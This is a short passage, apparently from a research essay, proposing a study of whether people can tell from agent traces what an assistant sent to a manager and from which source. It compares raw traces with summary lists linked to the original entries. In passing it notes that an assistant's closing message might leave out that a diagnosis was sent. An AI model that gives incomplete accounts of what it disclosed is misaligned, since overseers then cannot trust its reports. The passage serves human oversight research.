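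That study didn't involve agents, whose traces may be harder to read because they mix model output, tool calls and error messages. Researchers could test this by asking people what the assistant told the manager in a run like Ana's and where it got the information. They could compare how well people answer using the raw trace and using a short list of each recipient, the information sent and its source. The list should link to the original entries, because a language model writing it could leave out the diagnosis, as the assistant's closing message might.
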